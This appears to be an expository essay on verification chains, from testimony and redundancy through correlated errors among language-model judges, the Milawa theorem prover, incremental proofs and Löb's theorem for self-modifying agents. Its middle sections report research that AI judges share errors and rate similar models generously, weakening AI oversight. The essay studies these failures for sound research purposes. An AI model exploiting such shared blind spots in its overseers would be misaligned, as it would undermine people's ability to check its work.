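Philosophers have a parallel dispute about whether testimony can create knowledge or only pass it on. On the traditional view, testimony is like memory, which can preserve what someone learned but cannot be a source of new truths. Jennifer Lackey rejects this view in *Learning from Words*. Her best-known case is Stella, the creationist who teaches evolution. Defenders of the traditional view point to the biologists behind the textbook. They also reply that Stella only relays other people's words, like a voicemail service, and so isn't really testifying.

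*Can Testimony Generate Knowledge?* agrees that Lackey's case fails but holds that a variant by Peter Graham succeeds. In it, a creationist teacher finds a fossil showing that ancient humans once lived in the area, which nobody knew before. He tells his class what the fossil shows without believing it. The pupils learn something that no earlier speaker knew.

Even if Graham is right, the example doesn't conflict with the data-processing inequality. The teacher had the information from the fossil. He lacked the knowledge only because he refused to believe the evidence.

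A hearer can also know something that no speaker knew, by combining what several speakers say. Three witnesses may each be only five sixths sure of what they saw, which is not sure enough to know it. If they saw it independently and agree, the hearer can have odds of 125 to 1 in favor of what they report.

### Restoring a message by redundancy

In 1956 the mathematician John von Neumann showed how to build a reliable machine from unreliable parts. His method carries each signal on many wires at once and takes something like a majority vote at every stage. The voting parts can fail too, but the method still works if they fail rarely enough and independently of one another.

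If a yes-or-no message passes through ten stages with one messenger each, and each messenger is right 95% of the time, the message arrives correctly 67% of the time. Using three messengers at each stage raises this to 93%. Each messenger repeats the majority answer from the three in the stage before, still making a mistake 5% of the time, and the recipient takes a final majority. A stage then corrupts the message only if at least two of its three messengers err, which happens less than 1% of the time. With nine messengers per stage, the message arrives correctly 99.97% of the time.

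The votes have to happen along the way. Over fifty stages, nine messengers who vote at every stage deliver the right answer 99.8% of the time. Nine separate chains that compare answers only at the end are right 51% of the time, because each has lost nearly all its information by then. Hooper thought that ten separate oral traditions, each reduced to half certainty after 240 years, would together give odds of more than a thousand to one in favor of what they report, but if half certainty means even odds, the ten together would provide no evidence.

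The benefit of redundancy also depends on the messengers making different mistakes. Suppose 1% of the time something such as an ambiguous word misleads everyone at a stage at once. Adding messengers can't bring that stage's error rate below 1%, and over ten stages the message arrives correctly at most about 91% of the time. Browsers that require promises from more than one certificate log face the same limit if one fault can affect all the logs.

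### Models that make the same mistakes

Developers who ask several language models to check an answer are relying on the same kind of redundancy. How much they gain depends on a formula that Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, apply to pairs of models. If two models accept shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the false claims they see, and their errors have correlation ρ, then the share of false claims that both accept is

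*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

If two models each accept 10% of false claims, both will accept 1% of false claims if their errors are independent and 3.7% if their errors have a correlation of 0.3.

Measured correlations between models' errors are substantial. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies.

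Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion with a different measure in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Two models that are each 90% accurate will often agree because both are usually right, so the researchers subtracted the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy. They also counted different wrong answers as disagreement and accounted for each model's confidence. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More capable models made mistakes that were more alike, and harder questions explained little of this trend.

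This matters for oversight because models judge similar models generously. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the written answers of 39 models without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions, by 51% to 41%. All nine judges favoured models similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

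In a separate experiment, the researchers trained stronger models on the answers of weaker ones. The stronger models improved most on tasks where the two had initially differed most. The weaker models seem to have supplied knowledge the stronger ones lacked. But these results are correlations, and nobody has yet made a model less similar to its judge without also changing its abilities.

Larger panels suffer from the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and counted the majority view of 100 people as correct. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.391. A standard formula for the number of independent votes that *k* correlated judges are worth then gives

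*k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)ρ) = 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2.

With that correlation, an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, barely better than its best member at 71.8%. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

Some of these sentences are ambiguous, and the models may share a reasonable reading that most people don't. But when Kohli sorted the sentences by difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed about them, difficulty explained only 7% of the shortfall, or about 14% with finer sorting. The same calculation for human annotators gave 5.8 effective votes.

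Voting can even be less accurate than using the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models which got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the vote gave no way to identify which one. Without an answer key, though, a user does not know which model is best, and a vote may still protect them from choosing a poor one.

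A panel cannot pick the right answer if no member gives it, so the rate at which all its members fail together limits how accurate any vote can be. The correlations between pairs of models don't determine that rate. Take three judges, A, B and C, and four equally likely kinds of question. Suppose A and B fail on the first kind, A and C on the second, B and C on the third, and nobody on the fourth. Each judge fails half the time and each pair fails together a quarter of the time, as independent judges would, but the three never all fail together. Now suppose all three fail on the first kind, and only A, only B and only C on the other three. Each judge and each pair fails as often as before, but all three fail together a quarter of the time.

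*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured how often 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, all failed on the same problem. This happened on 5.2% of a set of competition mathematics problems, more than twice the 2.3% that a standard statistical model based on the pairwise correlations predicted. The estimate rests on only 17 such problems, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

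*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 among GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. The human figure comes from other research, so the comparison is rough. Even excellent forecasters share some errors, because a surprising event makes them all wrong at once.

Mixing models from different developers may not help much. In tests of 15 open models, Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method of reading the models' internal states, that share rose slightly. Choosing a more accurate checker can help more than choosing an unrelated one.

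Some errors that two models share can be detected without an answer key. If both models accept that sixty-one is larger than seventy-two and also that it is smaller, they must share an error. Gorbett and colleagues found that up to 37% of the claims two models jointly accepted were false, and that checking for such contradictions could establish that at least 11% were. The check misses errors shared by models that consistently reverse the truth, since those models never contradict themselves.

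*VoirDire* (2026) addresses a different shared fault, a bias toward long, fluent or neatly formatted answers. The scores alone cannot show whether judges agree because an answer is good or because it is long. The method therefore changes an answer's length or layout while trying to keep its quality the same, and checks whether the scores move. Correcting for the bias this reveals cut the average scoring error by up to 26.8% compared with existing ways of combining judges. The improvement depends on knowing that the changes were meant to preserve quality, and the judges' votes do not contain that information.

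## If each checker is proved sound by the one before, what does the last one gain?

Several models can approve the same mistake because each approval is only a judgment. Trust in a link is much better justified if the previous link can prove it reliable. The theorem prover Milawa is a chain of eleven checkers built on such proofs, and its developers measured what each new checker saved.

A theorem prover is a program that helps people write formal proofs and then checks them. Engineers use theorem provers to verify processors and software, where the proofs are too long and dull for mathematicians to review. But a convenient prover is complicated and may have faults of its own. *A Self-Verifying Theorem Prover* (Davis, 2009) lists reasoning errors that developers had fixed in 17 releases of ACL2, a widely used prover, since 1998. Milawa is a simplified version of ACL2, built to find out whether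 a checker simple enough for people to read could justify trusting such a prover.

### Eleven levels

That simple checker is Level 1. It takes a proof in which every step has a formula and the name of a rule, and confirms that each step follows its rule. It does not search for proofs. The checker is the first 800 lines of a 1,700-line program called the kernel, and a patient reader can compare those lines with a textbook account of the logic.

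Level 1 proofs are very long because the rules are so basic. For example, no rule turns "A or B" into "B or A". The user has to go through these steps:

1. Start with "A or B".
2. Add "not A or A", which the logic always allows.
3. Apply a rule called Cut, which takes "A or B" and "not A or C" and gives "B or C". With A in place of C, the result is "B or A".

Level 2 accepts this inference as a single step. It adds 26 such rules, one of which replaces 126 Level 1 steps, and still accepts everything Level 1 accepts.

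The kernel will replace Level 1 with Level 2 only if the user first supplies a Level 1 proof of Level 2's *fidelity*. The claim is:

For every proof *x* that Level 2 accepts, there is a proof *p* of the same formula that Level 1 accepts.

To prove this, Davis wrote a small program for each new rule that expands one use of the rule into Level 1 steps. He then proved that these programs always produce valid Level 1 proofs of the right formulas. The saving comes from not having to run the programs when checking a Level 2 proof, since they are already known to work.

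Level 2 then checks a proof that Level 3 is faithful to Level 1, Level 3 checks one for Level 4, and so on. By Level 11, a single step can apply a series of the prover's methods for simplifying a problem and splitting it into cases. The table compares versions of one proof that Milawa's developer built at different levels. The proof is about Milawa's method of evaluating expressions. Sizes are in millions of pairs, the units from which the Lisp programming language builds its data.

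| Level | New steps | Size of proof | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic rules of the logic | Over 25,000, unfinished | – |
| 2 | Simple rules for "and", "or" and "not" | 8,289 | 8.7 hours |
| 3 | Equality and basic functions | 4,310 | 89 minutes |
| 7 | Splitting a problem into cases | 222 | 31 minutes |
| 9 | Simplifying with unconditional rules | 129 | 7 minutes |
| 11 | All remaining methods | 27 | 3 minutes |

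The Level 1 version exhausted the computer's 32 gigabytes of memory. Another proof fit in memory at Level 1 but took more than three hours to check, compared with 13 seconds at Level 11.

The intermediate levels were necessary because a Level 1 or Level 2 proof of Level 11's fidelity would have been far too large to build. Each level had to be powerful enough to make the next fidelity proof manageable, yet simple enough for the level below to verify.

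### What Level 11 cannot do

Every formula that Level 11 accepts has a Level 1 proof. This includes the claims that the checkers are faithful. Level 2 accepts a proof that Level 3 is faithful, so that claim must also have a Level 1 proof, and the same reasoning applies at each level up to Level 11. The project's web page, *Milawa*, calls the first checker A and explains that the later ones "accept only the same formulas as A". In the first section's terms, the chain has no more reach than its first link, but it takes less effort.

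The user still depends entirely on Level 1. If its logic allowed a false theorem, Level 11 would accept that theorem too. Fidelity guarantees only that an accepted formula has a Level 1 proof, not that it is true. Level 1 could not have proved that all its own theorems are true, because no consistent theory of this kind can prove that about itself.

Level 11 can be no more reliable than a perfect run of Level 1, but it deserves more trust than an equally convenient prover that nobody has verified. Davis used Level 11 to find the fidelity proofs before there was any reason to trust it. He avoided circularity by translating each proof into a form that a lower level could check.

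The saving requires a lot of checking first. The complete set of proofs has 2,081 definitions and 13,563 theorems and takes up 8.4 gigabytes. Davis ran the checks on four computers with several versions of Lisp. The fastest complete run took 19 hours and the slowest 13 days. Some runs crashed or ran out of memory, but none rejected a proof. Users who want to check only one small theorem would do better to stay at Level 1.

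### Checking the first link

Reading the kernel's source code cannot reveal a fault in the Lisp system that runs it, as Thompson showed with his altered compiler. In *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, Davis and Myreen (2015) addressed this by using another theorem prover, HOL4, to prove that Milawa's logic is sound, that the kernel follows the logic, and that Jitawa, a Lisp system they wrote for the purpose, runs the kernel correctly. The last proof covers about 8,200 lines of machine code.

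The final theorem is that Milawa, running on Jitawa, never reports a false formula as proved. The theorem allows Jitawa to stop with an error message, so a program that always did so immediately would satisfy it. But Jitawa completed all of Milawa's fidelity proofs. Myreen (2019) reports in *Computational Reflection, Theorem Provers and Verification* that this took 128 hours, compared with 16 hours on a standard Lisp system.

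The work also uncovered two minor bugs in the kernel. Many careful readers had missed them, even though the kernel is only 1,700 lines long and was written to be obviously correct. Neither bug appears to have made a false theorem provable.

The new proof makes trust in Milawa rest on HOL4. HOL4 can prove Milawa's logic sound because HOL4's logic is stronger, so a sceptic can now ask why anyone should trust HOL4. Davis and Myreen acknowledge that their result also depends on the software and hardware that ran HOL4, their model of the processor, the operating system, and whether they stated the theorem correctly. Together these are much larger than Milawa's kernel. The user still gains reliability, because a serious flaw in the kernel would now go unnoticed only if the HOL4 proof had also gone wrong, though a faulty processor could compromise both.

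### Nothing new, but much shorter

Milawa's higher levels are like conservative extensions, which make a theory more convenient without letting it prove anything new in its original language. Logicians have worked out how much shorter proofs can become in such an extension. A standard example starts from Peano arithmetic, or PA, a theory of the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. PA has an axiom of induction for every property its language can express. By this axiom, if 0 has the property, and the next number has it whenever a number does, then all numbers have it.

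*Classical Predicative Logic-Enriched Type Theories* (2009) gives the axioms of ACA₀, a theory that adds sets of numbers to PA. For every property that the language of arithmetic can express, there is a set of exactly the numbers with that property. A single induction axiom about sets then replaces PA's infinite list of induction axioms.

ACA₀ proves nothing about numbers that PA cannot prove. Any mathematical structure that satisfies PA's axioms also satisfies ACA₀ if we count as sets only the collections of its numbers that some formula of arithmetic defines. This leaves its numbers unchanged. If PA cannot prove a statement about numbers, the statement is false in at least one such structure, so ACA₀ cannot prove it either.

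ACA₀'s proofs can nevertheless be enormously shorter. *Speedups for Presburger Arithmetic and Real Closed Fields* (2026) cites a result by the logician Pavel Pudlák that the difference can grow as fast as the function

exp\*(0) = 1, exp\*(*x* + 1) = 2^(exp\*(*x*)).

Its first values are 1, 2, 4, 16 and 65,536, and the next has almost 20,000 digits. An 81-digit number exceeds common estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe.

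The growth comes from removing the proof's lemmas, the intermediate results that are proved once and then used repeatedly. *Proof Theory* (2017) mentions cut elimination, a method that can turn an ACA₀ proof about numbers into a PA proof. Roughly speaking, the method replaces each use of a lemma with a copy of the argument for it. If that argument relies on other lemmas, the copies contain further copies, and the proof soon becomes unmanageably long.

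Other conservative extensions shorten proofs much less. *Lévy-Montague reflection is Π¹₁-conservative over WKL₀* (2026) compares several. WKL₀ adds to the weaker theory RCA₀ the principle that every infinite tree with at most two branches at each fork has an infinite path. Within a broad class of statements, WKL₀ proves nothing that RCA₀ can't, and translating a proof back into RCA₀ lengthens it only polynomially, for example by squaring or cubing its length.

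WKL₀ still proves nothing new in that class when we add another principle, modelled on one from set theory. But the addition shortens some proofs by more than any computable function that full second-order arithmetic, a far stronger theory, can prove to be defined for every input. So we cannot infer how much an extension shortens proofs from the fact that it proves nothing new.

### Is a proof that nobody could write within reach?

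One could reasonably say that Level 1 can already prove everything that Level 11 can, if the length of the proofs doesn't matter. The longer chain needs no new assumptions about the subject, and anyone who accepts PA has no grounds for rejecting ACA₀'s theorems about numbers. A program that listed every PA proof in order of length would eventually reach a proof of any such theorem.

But "eventually" may mean far longer than anyone could wait. Someone relying on PA alone would then never learn that the theorem holds, while someone using ACA₀ might learn it in an afternoon. Davis's unfinished Level 1 proof was a mild case of this problem, since a computer with more memory could probably have completed it. The longest PA proofs would not fit in any computer anyone could build.

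We believe that such a proof exists because of an argument about PA, which is separate from the proof itself. A few mathematicians who doubt that unimaginably large numbers exist would not accept that argument. They could agree with every PA proof they had ever read and still deny that this one exists.

Whether the proof counts as within the first link's reach therefore depends on why someone is asking. It does if they want to know what they must assume, because the extra links add no assumptions about numbers. But the extra links make a real difference to what a user can find out, so for that purpose the proof is beyond the first link's reach.

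### Proofs that certify earlier proofs

A fidelity proof certifies a method that people can use on many problems. Cryptographers build a different kind of chain, which certifies a single long computation while it runs. Valiant's 2008 paper *Incrementally Verifiable Computation* introduced it by imagining a calculation that takes many human generations. Each generation hands on its results so far, and the next wants evidence that they are correct before continuing. A complete record would provide that evidence but would soon be too long to check.

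Valiant's solution is to hand on a short proof that never gets longer. Write *c*ₜ for the state of the computation after *t* steps and πₜ for the proof that this state is correct. Whoever carries out step *t* starts with *c*ₜ₋₁ and πₜ₋₁, works out *c*ₜ, and produces a new proof πₜ of two things:

- They know a proof that the checker accepts for *c*ₜ₋₁.
- One correct step leads from *c*ₜ₋₁ to *c*ₜ.

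In recursive proof composition, the final user checks only the last proof, which is as short after a million steps as after one. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (2025) points out that such schemes let a person continue from a certified state that somebody else produced, without either having to trust the other.

The word "know" in the first statement is essential. These proofs are so short that convincing proofs of false claims exist, although finding one would take an impractical amount of computing. Showing only that a convincing proof exists would therefore be worthless. Valiant compares this with hearing that a reasonable person could be convinced of something. Because reasonable people can be misled, that isn't evidence, whereas hearing that a reasonable person is convinced would be.

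Like Level 11, an incremental proof can establish only what the user could have learned about the computation by repeating it. But its guarantee is weaker than Milawa's, because it also assumes that nobody has enough computing power, or a clever enough method, to forge a proof.

### Where long chains become harder to justify

Cryptographers use a procedure called an extractor to show that someone who produces a proof must know the previous one. Given the program that produced πₜ, the extractor recovers πₜ₋₁. Applying extractors repeatedly should lead back through the chain to either a false step or a forged proof, so cheating is infeasible if finding a forgery is infeasible.

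Each extraction can take much longer than running the program it examines. If each takes 1,000 times as long, going back ten levels takes 10³⁰ times as long as running the original cheating program. The argument then no longer rules out cheating, because finding a forgery that slowly does not contradict the assumption that forgeries are infeasible. This is a gap in the security argument and not a known attack.

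One remedy is to use fewer levels. Valiant merges neighbouring proofs in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, so a million steps require about 20 levels instead of a million. He also has to assume that extraction is unusually efficient, which he calls a "very strong" assumption. *On Constant-Round Concurrent Zero-Knowledge from a Knowledge Assumption* (2012) discusses a similar problem with Merkle trees, the structures behind certificate logs. Researchers avoided that problem by joining many branches at every node, which kept the number of levels fixed however large the tree became.

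More recent work relies on better-understood assumptions. Goldwasser and Kalai (2026), in *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation*, report that in 2022 two groups achieved incremental proofs for computations that involve no guessing. These proofs are secure as long as a standard problem called learning with errors is hard. The problem is to recover hidden numbers from equations that contain small random mistakes. In 2025 another group obtained guarantees for chains whose depth can grow polynomially, though in an idealised model of the cryptography. Afshar and Goyal, in *Verifiable Streaming Computation and Step-by-Step Zero-Knowledge*, extended incremental proofs to data that arrives while the computation is running.

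### When the computation asks for outside help

An AI system may consult a database or ask a person for a judgement during a task. A proof that it processed the answers correctly does not show that it used the answers it was actually given. If a single false answer could change the result, a checker would have to repeat nearly all the queries to be sure of catching it.

Goldwasser and Kalai give two ways around this. One works for computations where a wrong result requires at least a fixed share of the answers to be wrong. If that share is 10%, a checker who tests 50 random answers will miss the problem only about 0.5% of the time. Their scheme keeps the choice of answers secret, because a cheat who knew which answers would be tested could make sure those were right. They also prove that, for computations of this kind in general, no scheme with short public settings can let everyone check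 the proof by a fixed procedure that needs only a few queries.

Alternatively, the database or expert can sign every answer. Anyone can then check the proof without making queries, even when a single answer decides the result. But a signature shows only where an answer came from. A dishonest expert can sign a false statement, so every outside source becomes another root that the user has to trust. In return, unlike Milawa or an ordinary incremental proof, the chain can bring in information that its first link never had.

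### Programs that must justify their changes

Amin (2026), in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, applies Milawa's method to programs that rewrite themselves. Such programs are very hard to reason about because a change can alter the meaning of everything else in the program. Amin proposes that every change come with a proof that it is safe. A change can come from any source, including an untrusted language model, and a small checker called a gate decides whether to admit it.

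In Amin's working example, the program can change the interpreter that runs it, and so change what its own instructions do. The gate admits a change only if a proof in the language Lean establishes that the change is a conservative extension, which for programs means that whatever worked before must still give the same result.

One change gives a meaning to expressions that begin with a number, so that (2 3 4) becomes 2 × 3 × 4, or 24. The gate accepts it because existing expressions are unaffected, and (+ 1 2) still gives 3. A change that doubled every numerical result would be rejected, because (+ 1 2) would then give 6 and no valid proof could exist.

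Unlike Milawa's higher levels, the modified program can do something that the original could not. But the proof shows only that existing results stay the same. A rule that made (2 3 4) mean 2 + 3 + 4 would also leave them unchanged, so the gate cannot check which rule the user would prefer. Someone who wanted that guarantee would have to write a stricter requirement and supply proofs that met it.

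The program can even change the gate's requirements, but only with the approval of a gate one level up. Amin leaves open which combinations of programs and gates can work together, and how to analyse a system whose standards keep changing. Whatever the program changes, its users still have to trust the part of Lean that checks the proofs.

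## Why can a reasoner not prove an equally strong successor sound?

Milawa's basic logic cannot prove that its own theorems are true. Milawa's users hardly notice this limitation because they can decide for themselves whether to believe the logic. It matters much more for a program that must decide from its own proofs alone whether to hand its work to a successor.

### Löb's theorem

Peano arithmetic (PA) can describe its own proofs, because numbers can encode proofs and checking a proof is a calculation. So for every statement φ there is an arithmetical statement, written □φ, that is true exactly when PA proves φ.

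By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. Löb's theorem, from 1955, is more general. It concerns the reflection principle for a statement φ, which is □φ → φ, or "if PA proves φ, then φ". Anyone who trusts PA accepts this for every φ. But PA itself proves it only where it is no use:

If PA proves □φ → φ, then PA proves φ.

The derivation needs a sentence that refers to itself. For any φ, Gödel's methods supply a sentence L that PA proves equivalent to □L → φ, or "if PA proves this sentence, then φ". It also needs three facts about PA:

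- (a) If PA proves a statement, it also proves that it proves it, because a finite calculation can confirm the proof.
- (b) PA proves that if □(φ → ψ) and □φ, then □ψ.
- (c) PA proves □φ → □□φ.

Now suppose PA proves □φ → φ. Then it proves each of these lines:

1. L → (□L → φ), by the choice of L.
2. □L → □(□L → φ), from line 1 by (a) and (b).
3. □L → (□□L → □φ), from line 2 by (b).
4. □L → □□L, by (c).
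5. □L → □φ, from lines 3 and 4.
6. □L → φ, from line 5 and the assumption.
7. L, because L is equivalent to line 6.
8. □L, from line 7 by (a).
9. φ, from lines 6 and 8.

For example, "if PA proves that 2 + 2 = 5, then 2 + 2 = 5" is true, since PA doesn't prove that 2 + 2 = 5. But if PA could prove this sentence, it could also prove that 2 + 2 = 5. As *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out, Gödel's theorem is the special case in which φ is a contradiction. Saying that a contradiction would be true if PA proved it amounts to saying that PA doesn't prove one.

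A stronger theory has the same problem with its own proofs, because the derivation works for any theory that can do basic arithmetic and satisfies the three facts.

### A parent and an equally strong child

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied this to self-improving programs in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). An agent design *tiles* if agents with that design are willing to build more of the same, the way identical tiles repeat across a floor.

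Suppose a parent program acts only when it has proved, in a theory T, that the action is safe. It could build a child program that follows the same rule with the same T. Building the child is an action, so the parent must first prove that whatever the child does will be safe.

By reading the child's code, the parent can prove:

If the child does *b*, then T proves that *b* is safe.

It needs to prove:

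If the child does *b*, then *b* is safe.

The missing step is the reflection principle that if "*b* is safe" is provable, then *b* is safe. By Löb's theorem, the parent can prove this principle only if it can already prove that *b* is safe. So the parent would do *b* itself after finding a proof that *b* is safe, but it can't approve a child that would do *b* after finding the same proof.

The parent could get around this by working out in advance everything the child will do and proving each action safe, but then there would be little point in building the child. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares make this argument in a 2015 paper announced in *New report* by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. They reason that a parent that could predict a smarter child's actions in detail would already be as smart as the child. They call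 this the Vingean principle and conclude that the parent has to reason about the child in general terms.

Limiting the parent's trust in T to statements that particular actions are safe doesn't help much. *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* questions whether the parent needs to trust T on every formula, since these statements are arguably all it needs. But Löb's theorem applies to each statement separately, so if T cannot prove that *b* is safe, it cannot prove the reflection principle for that statement either.

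Limiting proof length alone does not help either. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) gives a version of Löb's theorem for programs that search only for proofs up to some length *k*. For any particular *k*, PA can prove that if φ has a proof no longer than *k*, then φ is true, by checking every proof up to that length. But a parent that did this would have done all the child's searching in advance.

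### Towers of theories

A parent can prove its child's theory sound if that theory is weaker. Let T+1 be T plus the principle that whatever T proves is true, let T+2 add the same principle about T+1, and so on. An agent using T+100 can build a child that uses T+99, which can build one that uses T+98. After a hundred generations, the last child uses plain T and cannot approve an equally capable successor. Starting above all the finite levels only postpones this, because the parent still has to pick a finite level for its child.

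Each step down also reduces what the reasoner can prove. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a branching monster that grows new ones after every cut. The player always wins, whatever the order of the cuts. PA can prove this for monsters of any particular height, but not for all heights at once. PA+1 can, because PA proves that it has a proof for every height, and PA+1 adds the assumption that what PA proves is true. A parent that used PA+1 would therefore have to build a child that could not prove something the parent could.

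Suppose instead that there is an infinite sequence of theories in which each one trusts the next. T₀ has the axiom □₁φ → φ for every sentence φ, where □₁ means "T₁ proves". T₁ has the same axioms about T₂, and so on. No theory trusts itself, and none is weaker than the one before it. But the theories differ only in their indices, so T₀ can prove that raising every index by one turns any proof in T₀ into a proof in T₁. T₀ therefore proves that if 0 = 1 is provable in T₀, it is also provable in T₁, and so is true by T₀'s axiom. This is a reflection principle for 0 = 1 in T₀ itself, so by Löb's theorem T₀ proves that 0 = 1. The same argument applies to every later theory, so all of them are inconsistent.

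Yudkowsky and Herreshoff repair the tower by attaching a condition to each axiom:

ψ(*n*) → (□ₙ₊₁φ → φ).

Here ψ(*n*) is the statement that *n* does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF, a set theory strong enough for most of mathematics. For any particular *n*, the theory can prove that *n* encodes no such proof, and so can prove the next theory up sound. But T₀ can raise the index of all its proofs only if ψ holds for every *n*. That would mean ZF is consistent, which PA is too weak to prove.

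The guarded tower is consistent, and each theory trusts one as strong as itself. But T₀ also proves that ZF is inconsistent. If ZF were consistent, the old argument would apply and T₀ could trust its own proofs. A proof in T₀ that ZF is inconsistent would then be trustworthy, which would contradict the assumption that ZF is consistent. T₀ can therefore prove that if it proves ZF inconsistent, then ZF is inconsistent. By Löb's theorem, it then proves that ZF is inconsistent. An agent that used this theory could trust its descendants, but it would also believe that some number encodes a contradiction in ZF, while proving that each number it examined does not.

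Fallenstein's *parametric polymorphism* avoids the false belief. It uses one theory, T_κ, for every generation. The symbol κ stands for some whole number, but no axiom settles which. The new axiom is

κ > 0 → (□φ(κ) → φ(κ − 1)),

where □ now means "T_κ proves". If T_κ proves something about κ, then it is true of the number one below κ, provided there is one.

Suppose each agent acts only if it can prove that the action will lead to no disaster for κ steps. If κ is zero, there is nothing to prove. If κ is positive, building the child takes one harmless step, and the axiom implies that the child's actions are safe for κ − 1 more. The parent can therefore prove safety for all κ steps and build a child with exactly its own theory.

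The theory is consistent because κ can be any number. With κ = 0, the axiom holds trivially. If all the axioms hold with κ = 5, then everything T_κ proves is true of 5, which is what the axiom requires when κ = 6. The same reasoning applies to every larger number. We can conclude from outside the theory that the agents are safe for a million steps, or any other number of steps. But the agents can't prove this, since T_κ does not prove that κ is greater than zero. It is also unclear what κ would mean to an agent that used it, and Yudkowsky and Herreshoff did not offer the theory as a realistic account of an agent's beliefs.

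### A theorem that nobody proved

Fallenstein gives an intuitive reason for these difficulties in *Naturalistic trust among AIs*. A young mathematician tells you a surprising theorem, and you ask her for the proof. She says she heard the theorem from her thesis advisor, who uses the same system of reasoning as she does and never states a theorem without checking the proof. The advisor heard it from her own advisor, who is just as careful. In this imagined world, history has no beginning, and the chain of careful advisors goes back forever. Each advisor's "proof" is that the previous advisor proved the theorem, and nobody has ever proved it.

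Something must therefore decrease at each step, so that after finitely many steps the chain reaches a person who did the actual proof. With ever weaker theories, the strength of the theory decreases, and with parametric polymorphism, κ decreases.

Our world probably does not have an infinite past, and Fallenstein expects Yudkowsky to object that infinite worlds cause many problems anyway. Fallenstein replies that one can reason about such worlds perfectly well in PA and ZF. If a theory allowed its users to accept theorems in this way, someone could turn the story into a formal proof of a contradiction. One such theory is PA with the added axiom that everything the enlarged theory proves is true, which is inconsistent by Löb's theorem.

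A commenter on Fallenstein's post suggests starting with one advisor who states only what some fixed theory proves, and letting every later advisor trust the one before as an axiom. This works, and it resembles a certificate chain with a trusted root, since each advisor trusts an earlier one, back to a known first. But a program that builds successors has to trust the programs that come after it, in a chain that may have no last member.

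### A count that runs down

The puzzle in *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* shows how a countdown can work. A program may get one of two offers: some chocolate, or the source code of a proposed successor. It is a winner if it accepts the chocolate, every successor it accepts would do the same, and so on down the chain. We assume the program can find out whether PA proves any given statement.

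One natural design accepts the chocolate and accepts a successor if PA proves that the successor is a winner. But such a program will reject a copy of itself. If PA proved that the program was a winner, it would also prove that the program never accepts N, a program that refuses chocolate, and therefore that PA never proves N is a winner. Since an inconsistent PA would prove everything, including that N is a winner, PA would have proved its own consistency.

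Another design accepts a successor Y if PA proves "if I am a winner, then Y is a winner". It accepts copies of itself, but it also accepts N. Suppose PA proves "if I am a winner, then N is a winner". Then the program accepts N, so it is not a winner, and the statement is true because its first half is false. So the statement is true if PA proves it, and by Löb's theorem PA does prove it.

The same kind of argument can also help programs cooperate. *Math for AI safety* describes FairBot, a program that cooperates with another program if PA proves that the other will cooperate. When two FairBots meet, a proof that they cooperate would make them cooperate, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists and they cooperate.

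In the post's solution, a program loses in one step if it refuses the chocolate, in two if it accepts a successor that refuses it, and so on. The winning design accepts the chocolate, and accepts a successor Y if PA proves that Y cannot lose in fewer steps than the program. A copy obviously passes. The program can't lose in one step, so if PA is sound, no successor it accepts can lose in one step. That means the program can't lose in two steps, so its successors can't either, and the argument continues for any number of steps. This shows that the program is a winner, assuming PA is sound. The people who wrote the program have to make that assumption because PA can't establish its own soundness.

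### Proofs that a proof exists

The mathematician Nik Weaver suggested a different approach. In MIRI's *Nik Weaver on Paradoxes of Rational Agency* (2014), he describes the basic difficulty as an inference that people would willingly make but that causes trouble when built into a formal system. His simple proposal keeps the system the same but changes the condition for acting. The agent may do X if PA proves that X is safe, or that PA proves X safe, or that PA proves that PA proves X safe, and so on for any finite number of repetitions.

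Suppose the agent finds a theorem prover that displays a lemma A. The agent has checked that the prover is reliable, so it can prove that PA proves A. If it can also prove that an action X is safe given A, then it can prove that PA proves X safe, and it may do X without concluding that A is true.

For a sound theory, the extra repetitions add no theorems. If PA proves φ, then by fact (a) it proves □φ. Conversely, if PA proves □φ and is sound, then it proves φ. Anyone who believes PA is sound can therefore let the agent act on □φ without any new risk. We can't carry out this argument inside PA, because PA would have to prove □φ → φ.

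An agent's theory needs to be sound here, not just consistent. By Gödel's theorem, adding the axiom "PA is inconsistent" to PA gives a consistent theory. That theory proves that PA proves everything, and therefore that the theory itself proves everything. An agent that followed Weaver's rule with this theory would consider every action permitted.

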